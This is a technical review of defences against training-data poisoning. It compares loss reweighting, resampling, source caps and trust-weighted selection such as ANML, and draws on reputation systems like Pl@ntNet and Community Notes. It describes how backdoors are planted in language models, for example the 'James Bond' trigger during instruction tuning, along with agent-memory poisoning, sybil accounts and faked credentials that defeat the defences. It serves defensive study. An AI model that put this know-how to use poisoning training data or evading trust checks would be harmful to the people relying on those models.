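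Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, studied how much data to keep when selecting examples by the model's errors instead of trust scores. Their method repeatedly retrains the model on a fixed share of the examples, those with the lowest error. Their proof for data with arbitrary or random errors covers only simple models and requires this share to be smaller than the share of clean examples.

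They also tested what happens when the trainer keeps too little data. In one test on handwritten digits, 60 percent of the labels were correct, and the wrong labels followed a consistent pattern. Training on all the data gave 66.7 percent accuracy. Keeping 55 percent of the data gave 85.0 percent, keeping 50 percent gave 85.9, and keeping 45 percent gave 79.8.

When only 30 percent of the labels were correct and the errors were random, keeping 15 percent of the data gave 68.0 percent accuracy, while training on all of it gave 80.9 percent. It seems reasonable to keep slightly less than the estimated clean share, but not much less when clean data is scarce.

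### Scaling the loss

The trainer can use every example instead of sampling them, and multiply each one's loss (a measure of the model's error on it) by its weight. This multiplies that example's gradient by the same amount. On average, it has the same effect on a training step as sampling in proportion to weight, but individual steps can differ a lot.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, showed how scaling the loss can go wrong. Their model had one parameter, which training could settle at either of two values, one better than the other. The better value suited a group that should have made up 60 percent of the data but made up only 10 percent. To correct this, scaling multiplies that group's loss by 6.

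Each training step uses a small random part of the data. In this case, most steps use the common group, and the occasional step with six times the usual loss overshoots. With a learning rate (step size) of 0.5, the paper's formulas imply that each scaled step near the better value increases the average squared distance from it by 30 percent, while each step with sampling reduces it by 45 percent. In the paper's simulation, scaled training moved to the worse value after a few steps, while sampled training stayed near the better one.

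This problem arises when a few trusted examples have to outweigh a lot of doubtful data. In the case with 300 poisoned examples, most of the data is trusted, and no weight is more than 1.4 times the average even when the scores are multiplied.

#### Weights can fade during long training

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found another problem with scaling. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely disappeared. Flipping 5 percent of the labels in each class barely changed this result.

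A large network can fit every training example, including those with low weights. Once it does, it no longer has to fit some examples less well to fit others better, so the weights matter much less. Removing images of one class from the training set did have a lasting effect, because the network was never trained on the removed images.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved part of the effect of weighting in Byrd and Lipton's tests, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. With L2 regularisation, the effect of a trust weight depends on both the weight and the strength of the penalty, so it is hard to predict what a weight of 0.1 will do.

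Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explained the pattern with a simplified network in which weights change how soon the network learns each distinction between classes, but not what it has learned by the end. They also trained a real network on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart at about step 183. With higher weights on the rare digits, it had improved on all four by step 70.

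These experiments suggest that a low weight may only delay the learning of poison, though none of them weighted examples by trust. In that case, stopping training early could help. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), a backdoor triggered by the phrase "James Bond" worked 21.4 percent of the time after two passes through the data and 92.8 percent after ten. Stopping after two passes also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 percent. That experiment didn't use trust weights either, so it doesn't show how long a low weight would delay the backdoor.

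The source weights in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* also scale the loss, so their effect could fade in the same way if someone used them to train a large network.

#### Drawing a sample only once

Sampling has a similar weakness if the trainer draws new examples throughout training. With product weights in the 1,000-example dataset, only about 1 percent of draws are poisoned examples. But over 500 passes, the number Zahn and colleagues used, each poisoned example would still appear about 17 times.

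Drawing one sample without repeats before training, and training only on that sample, is safer. If the sample is small enough, most of the poison never reaches the model. A sample of 200 would contain about 1 percent poison, but a sample of 700 would contain about 3 percent because the clean examples start to run out.

### Capping a source's share

The trainer can also limit how much of the data comes from any one source. Suppose one account submitted all 300 poisoned examples, many small accounts submitted the 700 clean ones, and no account may supply more than 5 percent of the training data. The trainer can then use at most 36 of the poisoned examples, however high their trust scores are.

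An attacker who splits the poison evenly among ten accounts would avoid this cap, because each account would supply only 3 percent of the data. The trainer could instead put one cap on all low-trust accounts together, but honest newcomers would then share it with the attacker. Neither cap would stop a backdoor that needs only a few examples.

*Utility Under Attack* argues for a cap on untrusted material in an AI agent's stored memory. The system it tested ranked memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trust level of the channel they came from. At the original setting, trust could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. Poison worded like the question had a similarity advantage of 0.32, so the trust term made no significant difference to accuracy.

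A higher trust weight raised that limit to 0.544. This kept poisoned memories from ranking first for 98 percent of the questions, but it also blocked genuine memories from untrusted channels. When the correct answers came through such a channel, the system retrieved none of them for the 120 questions. Accuracy was 4 percent, compared with 86 percent without trust weighting.

A cap would let some untrusted memories through no matter how low their scores were, though the paper did not test one. ANML's blend is also a weighted sum, so combining it with a cut could cause a similar jump, where a small change in α decides whether the trainer keeps or discards a whole group of contributors.

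### What the gate guarantees

Zahn and colleagues claim that the two-stage gate guarantees ANML will never do worse than the best available baseline, but their proof covers only two of the gate's three outcomes. By construction, ANML matches equal-weight training when the gate selects equal weights, and it matches Krum when the gate selects q alone.

The proof does not cover the blend. If bad trust scores happen to correlate with q, the gate uses them, and the result can be worse than Krum. When Zahn and colleagues lowered the correlation threshold from 0.3 to 0.1, the gate did 15 percent worse than Krum in the worst case. At 0.3, it did no worse in their tests, but this is not guaranteed.

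Krum is not always a good fallback either. On Covertype, a gate that fell back to Krum would have done worse than using all the data. Zahn and colleagues used the blend without the gate in the Covertype test where trust scores made up for Krum's mistakes.

#### One newcomer can switch off the first stage

On Zahn and colleagues' scales, a newcomer whose data nobody else has checked has a v × r between 0.06 (0.20 × 0.30) and 0.15 (0.30 × 0.50). The first stage requires v × r to exceed 0.35 for every example, so one such newcomer switches it off for the whole dataset.

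Even with a verified affiliation, a newcomer scores at most 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, which isn't enough because the score has to be higher than 0.35. An established contributor with unchecked data scores at most 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27.

In Zahn and colleagues' trials without poison, the gate selected equal weights every time, so those trials can't have included anyone with a v × r of 0.35 or less. Honest novices in a separate experiment had a v × r of at most 0.30, so the first stage could never have applied there.

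The trainer could relax the rule and require, for example, only 95 percent of the examples to pass. That would allow for some newcomers, but an attacker who poisoned less than 5 percent of the data could then get all the poisoned examples into training at full weight.

The first stage also offers no protection if the attacker's scores are above 0.35. If all other contributors' scores are too, the gate lets all the poisoned data into training.

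#### A weak q can hide good trust scores

The second stage checks whether q and v × r agree, but when they disagree, it doesn't show which is wrong. In the 1,000-example dataset, suppose q varies at random instead of being the same for everyone. Its correlation with v × r is then about 0, so the gate falls back to Krum. If the top 70 percent by q are kept, about 30 percent of the kept data is poison, even though the trust scores separate the two groups perfectly.

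The same thing can happen when q is only fairly weak. If q and v × r are related only because both reflect whether the data is good, their correlation is

correlation of q with quality × correlation of v × r with quality

Zahn and colleagues consider 0.7 realistic for v × r. If q's correlation with quality is 0.4, the product is 0.28, and the gate discards the better of the two signals. They acknowledge that the threshold can waste useful information when correlations are moderate.

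This is more likely when poisoned examples are rare. Suppose poisoned examples score 0.625 lower than clean ones on v × r and 0.3 lower on q, and that the standard deviations within each group are 0.1 for v × r and 0.2 for q. If 30 percent of the data is poisoned, the correlation between q and v × r is about 0.53, so the gate uses the blend. If 1 percent is poisoned, which is far more than many backdoors need, the correlation is about 0.08 and the gate falls back to Krum, although the gap in trust scores is just as wide.

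A trainer with a trusted reference set could train one model with equal weights, one with Krum and one with the blend, then keep the model that does best on the trusted examples. This would take three training runs and could still miss a backdoor.

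## How much trust weights helped, and how accurate they had to be

Zahn and colleagues tested ANML on five small public datasets: 178 wines, 569 breast tumours, 1,797 images of digits, 20,000 patches of forest (Covertype) and 32,561 census records (Adult). In the standard test, they gave 30 percent of the training examples a random wrong label and kept the 70 percent with the highest weights. They then trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, for 500 passes through the data.

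None of these datasets records who contributed what, so the researchers generated v and r using their knowledge of which examples were poisoned. The table shows the ranges in their main setting, which they call moderate reliability.

| Score | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| v | 70% score 0.70–0.85 | 20% score 0.40–0.55, the rest lower |
| r | 50% score 0.65–0.85 | 25% score 0.40–0.55, the rest lower |

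A poisoned example could therefore have a v × r of at most 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30, while a clean example with two high scores had at least 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.46. The experiments show how well the weighting works when the scores separate good data from bad this clearly, but not whether peer review or a long track record would separate them equally well.

### Results with 30 percent wrong labels

On the wine data, each added score lowered the error until age came in. The figures are averages over 100 trials.

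| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| No defence | 26.0% |
| Krum (q only) | 12.4% |
| q × v | 7.6% |
| q × v × r | 4.6% |
| q × v × r × T | 5.5% |

The wine data has no meaningful dates, so the age factor T could not help there. Zahn and colleagues also ran a test in which older labels were more likely to be out of date. T slightly increased the blend's error at three of the four rates of ageing and when nothing aged. At the remaining rate it reduced the error from 14.4 to 12.6 percent, but that could easily be chance.

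The improvement came from cleaner training data. Of the wine examples Krum kept, 85 percent were clean, compared with 99 percent for ANML's blend. Choosing at random would have given 70 percent.

#### Which score did the work

The researchers also tested the scores separately and in combination. The table shows how much each version reduced the error compared with Krum.

| Scores used | Wine | Breast tumours |
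|---|---|---|
| v | 28% | 6% |
| r | 18% | 0% |
| q × v | 34% | 7% |
| q × r | 39% | 6% |
| v × r | 58% | 44% |
| q × v × r | 68% | 44% |

The two trust scores, v and r, together accounted for most of the improvement, and adding q made no difference on the tumour data. A trainer may still need gradients, because the researchers derived v and r from the right answers, whereas they computed q from the data, as a real trainer would.

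The large gain from multiplying v and r may also depend on how the simulation assigns errors to the two scores. If it draws the scores independently, only 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 percent of the poisoned examples get a moderate value on both. Real scores are probably both wrong more often than that, because an insider at a respected hospital, for example, benefits from both the hospital's verified affiliation and its good record.

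#### Larger datasets

Zahn and colleagues report most of their results as improvements over Krum, and that comparison can make a small benefit look large. The last column of this table compares the blend with training on all the data without a defence.

| Dataset | No defence | Krum | ANML's blend | Reduction against Krum | Reduction against no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 27.3% | 28.3% | 7.8% | 72% | 71% |
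| Covertype | 29.3% | 34.1% | 28.8% | 16% | 2% |
| Adult | 18.9% | 17.7% | 17.3% | 2% | 8% |

The benefit on digits is large by either measure. On Covertype, the 16 percent mostly reflects how badly Krum did. The blend beat undefended training by only half a percentage point, which could be chance with ten trials per dataset.

Random wrong labels probably do less damage in a large dataset. When 30 percent of the labels are wrong and there are seven classes, each wrong class gets an average of 5 percent, so the true label is still by far the most common. A small network can't easily memorise the wrong labels among 20,000 patches of forest, as it can among 178 wines, so it learns the general pattern instead. The trust scores may have had little damage to repair, but this is uncertain because the paper gives no error rates for these three datasets without poison. An attacker who always changed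 one class to another would do more harm, because the wrong labels wouldn't be spread across several classes.

### More poison, less poison and none

Another test on the wine data varied the share of poison.

| Poison | No defence | ANML's blend | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 14.8% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| 30% | 25.0% | 3.8% | 11.8% |
| 40% | 38.2% | 12.1% | 27.4% |
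| 50% | 48.8% | 26.8% | 42.7% |

With no poison, the cut removes only good data, and the error rises from 1.9 to 2.9 percent. The size of this increase is uncertain. ANML's error varied between 2.2 and 2.9 percent across 0, 10 and 20 percent poison, even though it trains on the same number of clean wines at all three levels if the scores rank the examples perfectly.

At 50 percent poison, even a perfect ranking leaves 29 percent poison in the kept data. ANML's error at that level was 26.8 percent, close to the 25.0 percent for undefended training on data with 30 percent poison. The simulated scores were evidently accurate enough that the main limit was how much data was removed.

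One result from the paper's appendix fits this explanation less well. When ANML kept 90 percent of the data, at least 22 percent of what remained was poison, but the error was 8.2 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for undefended training with slightly less poison. Perhaps the poison that got through had the most ordinary gradients and did the least harm.

#### Who pays for the cut

In a separate experiment, a quarter of the data was malicious and the rest came equally from novices, intermediate contributors and experts. ANML kept none of the malicious data, all of the experts' data and 78 percent of the novices' data. Krum kept 31 percent of the malicious data, 88 percent of the experts' data and 75 percent of the novices' data. The error was 8.6 percent with ANML and 15.5 percent with Krum.

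The cut removes 30 percent of the data and only 25 percent was malicious, so ANML had to discard some honest data, nearly all of which came from novices. Zahn and colleagues describe this as distinguishing good contributors from better ones. But they mention no difference in accuracy between the novices' data and the experts', so the improvement may come entirely from excluding the malicious data.

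#### Results that differ between tables

Comparing methods within one of the paper's tables is safer than comparing them across tables, because results for the same or similar tests vary. Three tables include the blend on the wine data with 30 percent poison and moderately reliable scores, with errors of 1.2, 3.8 and 4.3 percent. Krum's error in similar tests ranges from 9.3 to 12.4 percent. Without poison, its error is given as 2.3 percent in one place and 3.6 percent in another.

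The abstract also misleadingly reports that 20 percent of the data, chosen for quality, beat all the data with equal weights by 47 percent. The underlying table instead compares ANML on 20 percent of the data, at 5.5 percent error, with Krum on all of it, at 10.4 percent.

### How accurate the scores had to be

Zahn and colleagues tested how accurate the scores must be by varying the correlation between the score (v × r) and whether an example was clean. A correlation of 1 means the score tracks quality perfectly, and 0 means it carries no information. The table shows the change in error relative to Krum on the wine data with 30 percent poison.

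| Correlation | Error with the product | Product | Gate | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 21.4% | 85% worse | same | 5% worse |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 31% worse | same | 8% better |
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 3% better | 14% better | 25% better |
| 0.7 | 7.0% | 40% better | 35% better | 45% better |
| 1.0 | 3.1% | 74% better | 80% better | 80% better |

The gate and blend figures come from a second set of runs, in which the product did 79 percent worse than Krum at zero correlation.

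Random scores hurt the product most because, unlike the blend, it lets a low v × r cancel an excellent q. The gate falls back to Krum, so it avoids the loss but also gains nothing at a correlation of 0.3.

Zahn and colleagues conclude that trust scores need a correlation above 0.5 to help. The product overtook Krum at that point, but the blend was already ahead of Krum at 0.3. Even with random scores, the product did better than no defence, with 21.4 percent error compared with 25 to 26 percent. It still contained q, which was useful on this dataset.

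They call 0.7 realistic and assume that scientific credentials reach 0.6 to 0.8, but they did not measure this on real contributors.

### Why 0.5 is not a general threshold

Like the gate's correlation between q and v × r, this one falls when poison is rare, so the same trust signal can pass the 0.5 test in one dataset and fail it in another. A simple signal makes this easy to calculate. Suppose some examples carry a badge showing that their contributor passed an audit. Let p be the share of the data that is poisoned, a the share of clean examples with a badge, and b the share of poisoned examples with one. The share of all examples with a badge is

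m = (1 − p)a + pb

and the correlation between having a badge and being clean is

(a − b) × √[p(1 − p) / (m(1 − m))]

If 70 percent of the clean examples and none of the poisoned ones have a badge, then a = 0.7 and b = 0. With 30 percent poison, m is 0.49 and the correlation is

0.7 × √(0.21 / 0.2499) = 0.64

With 1 percent poison, m is 0.693 and the correlation is

0.7 × √(0.0099 / 0.2128) = 0.15

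The badge excludes every poisoned example in both cases. The correlation is lower in the second case because nearly all the examples without a badge are now clean.

The next table adds two cases. In one, the poison share is 7 percent, roughly the share of Wikipedia edits that *Wikipedia Vandalism Detection* reports as vandalism. In the other, attackers obtain a badge for 16 percent of their poison. The last two columns show how much of the training data is poison if the trainer keeps only examples with a badge, or fills up to 70 percent of the data with randomly chosen examples that lack one.

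| Poison in the data | Poison with a badge | Correlation | Poison if only badged data is kept | Poison if 70% is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0.64 | 0% | 18% |
| 30% | 16% | 0.50 | 9% | 19% |
| 7% | 0% | 0.37 | 0% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.15 | 0% | 0.03% |

When 30 percent of the training data is poisoned, the correlation drops below 0.5 once about 16 percent of the poison has a badge. When 1 percent is poisoned, even if no attacker obtains a badge, the correlation stays below 0.5 unless about 97 percent of the clean examples have one. A trainer who required a correlation of 0.5 would therefore reject a signal that could remove all the poison.

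A high correlation doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the first row, badges cover only 49 percent of the data, so a trainer who keeps 70 percent must also keep many examples without a badge, and more than half of those are poisoned. The same rule removes almost all the poison when the correlation is only 0.15.

The threshold of 0.5 therefore doesn't transfer to datasets with a different share of poison. It also depends on how well Krum performs. On Covertype, a method could beat Krum and still do worse than no defence. The shares a and b are more useful to report, because they describe the signal itself and trainers can combine them with their own estimates of p. But to measure b, trainers need examples of poison from the kind of attack they expect.

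### Keeping doubtful data at a lower weight

ANML's experiments discard the examples with the lowest weights. In *Towards trust-based data weighting in machine learning*, Murphy, Roedig and colleagues (2023) tested whether keeping such data but giving it less influence works better. For their experiment at University College Cork, they assumed that data reaches the trainer from many devices and networks, some more secure than others.

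The first task was to predict Californian house prices from location and income. The researchers marked between 10 and 90 percent of the training data as suspect. Each suspect entry had a 50 percent chance of having its latitude moved two degrees north, which can place an expensive city home among cheap farmland. They then compared three ways of training:

- Use all the data with equal weights.
- Discard the suspect data.
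- Use all the data, with a trust score of 10 for normal entries and 1 for suspect ones.

The third option did best. With unaltered data, the model explained 82 percent of the variation in prices. When only a small part of the data was suspect, discarding that part did little or no harm. As the suspect share grew, discarding it left too little data to learn from, while weighting all the data equally let the false locations distort the model.

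The scores of 10 and 1 largely explain this. If each entry's influence is proportional to its score and 90 percent of the data is suspect, the altered half of that data has 45 / (100 + 90) = 24 percent of the total weight, compared with 45 percent under equal weights. The other half of the suspect data is good, and even the altered entries still have the correct income and price. Discarding all the suspect data would leave only a tenth of the training set.

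In the second task, a decision tree predicted the occupations of a bank's customers, and the researchers replaced the occupations in the suspect data with random ones. Weighting by trust was again generally the best of the three. But this is much weaker evidence, because the model was right only 41.1 percent of the time even with unaltered data, and all the results were within about two percentage points of each other.

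Murphy and colleagues also set the scores using their knowledge of which data they might have altered, so no altered entry got a high score and no honest entry outside the suspect group got a low one. Their alterations left much useful information intact, which favours keeping the data. But a low weight may not be enough to stop a model from learning a backdoor.

### Tests with real reputation data

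#### Trust scores for plant watchers

Pl@ntNet, an app that identifies plants from photographs, uses trust scores to decide which labels enter its training data. Users upload pictures, name the species and vote on other people's pictures. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, describe the method and test it on 9 million votes by 823,251 users. It works like this:

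1. Every user starts with a weight of 0.74.
2. For each picture, the species with the greatest total weight of votes becomes the provisional label.
3. The system counts the number n of different species that each user has identified correctly according to these labels. A species identified only on other people's pictures counts for a tenth.
4. The user's new weight is √n − n^0.2 + 0.74. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the labels settle.
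5. A picture enters the training data if its label has a total weight of at least 2 and at least 70 percent of the weight of all votes on that picture.

A user with eight species has a weight of 2.05 and can validate a picture alone. A user with 100 species has a weight of 8.2, enough to outvote eleven newcomers.

To check the labels, Lefort and colleagues found 98 botanical experts among the users and treated their identifications as correct. On 26,811 pictures, the trust-weighted labels matched the experts' 99 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for a simple majority vote. A rule that required two votes and a two-thirds majority scored 60 percent, mainly because it left many pictures without a label. It would have kept 23 percent of all the pictures for training. The trust-weighted method was much better at keeping rare species. On pictures where users disagreed, it recovered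 almost 90 percent of the species that the experts had named, compared with 71 percent for the majority vote.

The 99 percent figure is inflated because the votes the system counted included the experts' own. Over a third of the test pictures had no other vote, so any method that accepted the expert's vote got them right. The test also included no deliberate poisoning, and the researchers did not compare models trained on the different sets of labels.

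The score rises with breadth of knowledge, but mistakes don't lower it. When Lefort and colleagues let their own AI model vote as an ordinary user, its weight grew large enough to override the human users' votes. The next model would then have learned mostly from the previous model's predictions. They got better results by fixing the AI's weight at 1.7, too low to validate a picture alone, and counting its vote only when its confidence was high.

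#### Popularity as a stand-in for trust

Many trainers have no reputation scores but can see how popular a source is. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users can give a project a star. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) trained two language models with 1.1 billion parameters each, one on code from all projects and the other only on code from projects with at least five stars.

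The filter made the model worse on every benchmark. When the researchers hid one line of a program, the model trained on all the code restored it exactly in 64 percent of Java problems, 61 percent of JavaScript problems and 42 percent of Python problems. With the filter, these figures fell to 54, 57 and 37 percent. The filter had removed more than 60 percent of the code, which could explain part of the drop. But the filtered model fell behind early in training, so Ben Allal and colleagues think the quality of the remaining data also contributed to the drop.

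*OpenCoder* (2024) repeated the comparison with models of 1.5 billion parameters and also advises against filtering by stars. The code left after filtering was less varied, and the model's training loss was lower, so a trainer who looked only at that loss might conclude that the filter had worked.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) sorted web pages by their site's PageRank, a measure of how many important sites link to it, and divided them into five groups. Models trained on any one group, including the highest-ranked, did worse than a model trained on a random sample of the whole collection. Selecting sites of similar rank probably made the text less varied. The amount of data does not explain the difference.

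These tests show that using a plausible signal can be worse than using none. None of them involved poisoned data, so they measure only what a trainer loses by using such a signal. Stars and links also measure popularity, which is a poor substitute for a record of good contributions.

#### Finding vandals and bad raters

Wikipedia has real records of bad behaviour. STiki, a tool for finding vandalism there, scores each user's reputation from their past edits. *VEWS* (2015) tested how well this score identified vandals from their first few edits and found it less than 60 percent accurate. If half the users were vandals and the score was wrong equally often about both groups, 60 percent accuracy would mean a correlation of only 0.2 between being classed as a vandal and being one.

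Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, weights contributors when it trains a model on their ratings. Users write notes about misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The model estimates each note's quality after allowing for the raters' political leanings. An early version, described in *Birdwatch* (2022), first gave every note a provisional verdict. It then removed raters who had agreed with fewer than 66 percent of these verdicts and trained the model again. This rule and a similar one for note authors removed about half the raters and ratings.

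Weights can make better use of the ratings than a cutoff. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes a model that learns a weight for each rater. A rater gains influence if their ratings follow the estimated quality of the notes after the model adjusts for the rater's politics and general generosity. In a test on 45 million real ratings, this method needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the model that gives every rater equal weight. Nobody knows the true quality of the notes, so the researchers judged accuracy by consistency with estimates from many more ratings.

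This kind of reputation is reliable only if the consensus behind it is accurate. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters, some of whom deliberately marked down helpful notes. When fewer than about 10 percent of raters did this, the reputation filter removed most of them or they did little damage. When about 12 percent did it consistently, the filter stopped working and the system published none of the helpful notes. The bad raters had shifted the verdicts that the filter checked every rater against, so it no longer identified them as bad.

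## Testing the defence against faked trust

When training data is weighted by trust, an attacker can try to make himself look trustworthy instead of making his poisoned data look clean. The table lists five ways to do this, the scores each one corrupts and what makes it harder.

| Attack | Scores it corrupts | What raises its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Invented credentials | v | Confirming each credential with whoever issued it |
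| Stolen accounts | v and r | Well-protected signing keys, fast revocation, dated records |
| Good behaviour, then abuse | r | Random audits of trusted contributors, limits on what one person can change |
| A fresh identity after punishment | r | Little weight for newcomers, an entry fee, one identity per person |
| Sybil accounts | q and r | Identity checks, treating linked accounts as one source |

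### Invented credentials and stolen accounts

A false credential works best when nobody contacts the organisation that supposedly issued it. A false claim to work at a known laboratory could raise a contributor's v from 0.20–0.30 to 0.60–0.70 on the scale that Zahn and colleagues suggest, but one email to the laboratory might expose the lie. Faking an independent reproduction is harder, because the attacker needs a second laboratory that will vouch for him.

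Stolen accounts are harder to spot because their records are genuine. The thief takes over the owner's verified identity and track record, and can produce valid signatures if he also has the signing key. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that an authority that certifies identities must also discover and revoke lost or stolen ones.

The date an account is stolen matters more than the date someone reports the theft. If a thief takes over a hospital's account in March and the hospital notices in May, the trainer has to review everything the account has sent since March, which is only possible with dated records. By then, any model built in April was already trained on the thief's data.

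### Good behaviour followed by abuse

The best-known case of patiently earned trust involves XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending it useful improvements. Other accounts, which many investigators suspect belonged to the same party, pressed the overworked maintainer to accept help. By 2023 Jia Tan could publish new versions.

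In February 2024, more than two years after first contributing to XZ Utils, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given the attacker control of many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it 34 days later because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long.

A reputation score would not have prevented this, because the harmful contribution would have arrived while the contributor's score, r, was still high. Under the beta formula, one bad contribution after 100 good ones lowers r only from 0.99 to 0.98. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it lowers r from 0.92 to 0.83.

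The trainer could wait a few weeks before using new data, even data from trusted contributors. This gives the owner of a stolen account time to report the theft. The delay might not have helped with XZ Utils, because Freund noticed the problem only by running the new version.

Random audits are another option. If the trainer audits 5 percent of all contributions and the attacker needs 50 poisoned ones, the chance of auditing at least one of them is 92 percent. But the auditor has to recognise the poison. Zeng and colleagues found that annotators caught about 14 percent of images with correct labels and altered content. At that rate, the chance of catching the attacker falls to 30 percent.

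#### How quickly reputation falls

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) simulated AI agents that share a stored memory, a setting outside model training, and measured how trust falls once abuse begins. One agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then wrote false information for another 100. Its trust score fell from 0.90 to 0.25, below the system's 0.3 cutoff for blocking an agent.

The defence lowered the attacker's trust score to 0.3, but only after the attacker had done a lot. If each harmful operation lowered the score by the same rule, reaching 0.3 would have taken about 77 of them. Shafahi and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned images to attack a fully retrained network.

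Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, simulated a trust score for the sources of documents that an AI system looks up to answer questions. With each new event, the score keeps 99.5 percent of a source's bad record but only 98 percent of its good one, so bad behaviour affects the score for longer.

Only confirmed poisonings count against a source. The number needed to cancel a trusted source's advantage over an unknown one depends heavily on the share of documents assumed to be poison. A source with the best possible record lost its advantage after 19 confirmed poisonings when the assumed share was 34 percent, but after 3 when it was 5 percent.

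An attacker can also mix good and bad contributions indefinitely. In the same model, the attacker's source keeps its advantage as long as less than 11.5 percent of its documents are confirmed as poison, or less than 1.3 percent if the system's expected rate of poison is low.

The stricter setting also hurts honest sources, because a reviewer's mistake lowers the score just as a real poisoning does. If reviewers wrongly flagged 9 percent of an honest source's data, the same share that Zeng and colleagues' annotators wrongly flagged, the source would keep its advantage under the first setting and lose it under the second. A trainer who makes reputation fall quickly therefore needs accurate reviewers.

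### Fresh identities and sybil accounts

If accounts are free, contributors can get rid of a bad reputation by opening new ones. Under the beta formula, a newcomer whose first contribution is bad falls from a trust score of 0.50 to 0.33, and can return to 0.50 by opening a new account.

Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people meet repeatedly, can cooperate or cheat, and can change their names whenever they like. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built up a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does substantially better, so honest newcomers must accept poor treatment only because others might cheat.

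A trainer could use an account's first 20 contributions only to build its record. If two bad contributions then get the account banned, an attacker who needs 50 poisoned examples has to open 25 accounts and supply 500 good contributions. This makes the attack harder only if good contributions take effort. If the attacker can copy them from a public dataset, they take almost no effort, so the trainer should also check for copies.

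Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees and identities that people can't replace. An intermediary would give each person one pseudonym for a particular community, without revealing who is behind it. Newcomers would no longer need to accept worse treatment at first, because nobody could escape a bad record by changing pseudonyms.

Limiting each person to one identity would also stop sybil accounts, which an attacker can run all at once. These accounts can raise r by rating each other and q by agreeing with each other, and the attacker can split the poison among them to stay under a per-source cap.

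Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that without a central authority, one attacker can always pose as many contributors, except under unrealistic assumptions. For example, a system might ask every account to solve a computing puzzle. This limits the number of accounts only if everyone has similar computing power and the system tests all the accounts at once. Otherwise an attacker can run extra accounts by using more machines, or by using one machine to solve the puzzles for several accounts in turn.

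A central authority has to ensure that each person gets only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for this, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person check. Such checks are manageable for 50 hospitals but expensive for a million app users. A trainer with a large public app may do better to verify only contributors who want more weight than a newcomer gets.

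### ANML's attack tests

Zahn and colleagues tested faked trust on the wine data, with 30 percent of the examples coming from attackers. In one attack, they flipped labels and gave the poisoned examples high values of v and r. In another, they also disguised the poison's gradients as described earlier. The table gives the average error over 30 trials. The last column is the correlation between q and v × r, which the gate checks before it uses the trust scores.

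| Attack | No defence | Krum | Blend | Gate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, low trust | 29.1% | 9.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.70 |
| Flipped labels, faked trust | 29.1% | 9.3% | 20.5% | 9.3% | −0.18 |
| Disguised gradients, low trust | 26.1% | 9.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.68 |
| Disguised gradients, faked trust | 26.1% | 9.0% | 15.4% | 9.0% | −0.02 |

Faked credentials raised the blend's error from 2.2 to 20.5 percent, more than twice Krum's error. The gate fell back to Krum under both attacks with faked trust, so it avoided most of that damage. The correlation between the two scores turned negative in the simpler attack because the poison had high trust scores and unusual gradients. When the attackers also disguised the gradients, the scores were almost unrelated.

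The fallback still left the attacker better off. The fakes raised the gate's error from 2.2 percent, with honest trust scores, to 9.3 percent. By faking some credentials, an attacker can make the trainer ignore all credentials, including the real ones held by honest contributors.

It is uncertain how much faked trust harms the blend. In a separate test on the same data, 40 percent of attackers had faked credentials and many honest contributors had mediocre ones. The blend was 23 percent worse than Krum on average in that test, with a very wide spread between trials, compared with 120 percent worse in the table. On the breast tumour data, it was 4 percent worse.

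#### When only a few attackers fake their trust

In the test with disguised gradients, 60 percent of the attackers faked their credentials. Those attackers supplied 18 percent of the dataset, enough to change a correlation over all the examples. Zahn and colleagues did not test smaller shares.

In the earlier example of the gate, 30 percent of the data was poison with low trust scores, and the correlation between q and v × r was 0.53. The next table uses this example to illustrate how the correlation changes as more of the poison gets trust scores like those of clean data. The gate falls back when the correlation is 0.3 or lower.

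| Share of the poison with faked trust | Share of the dataset | Correlation | What the gate uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.53 | Blend |
| 3% | 1% | 0.52 | Blend |
| 20% | 6% | 0.46 | Blend |
| 50% | 15% | 0.33 | Blend |
| 60% | 18% | 0.29 | Krum |

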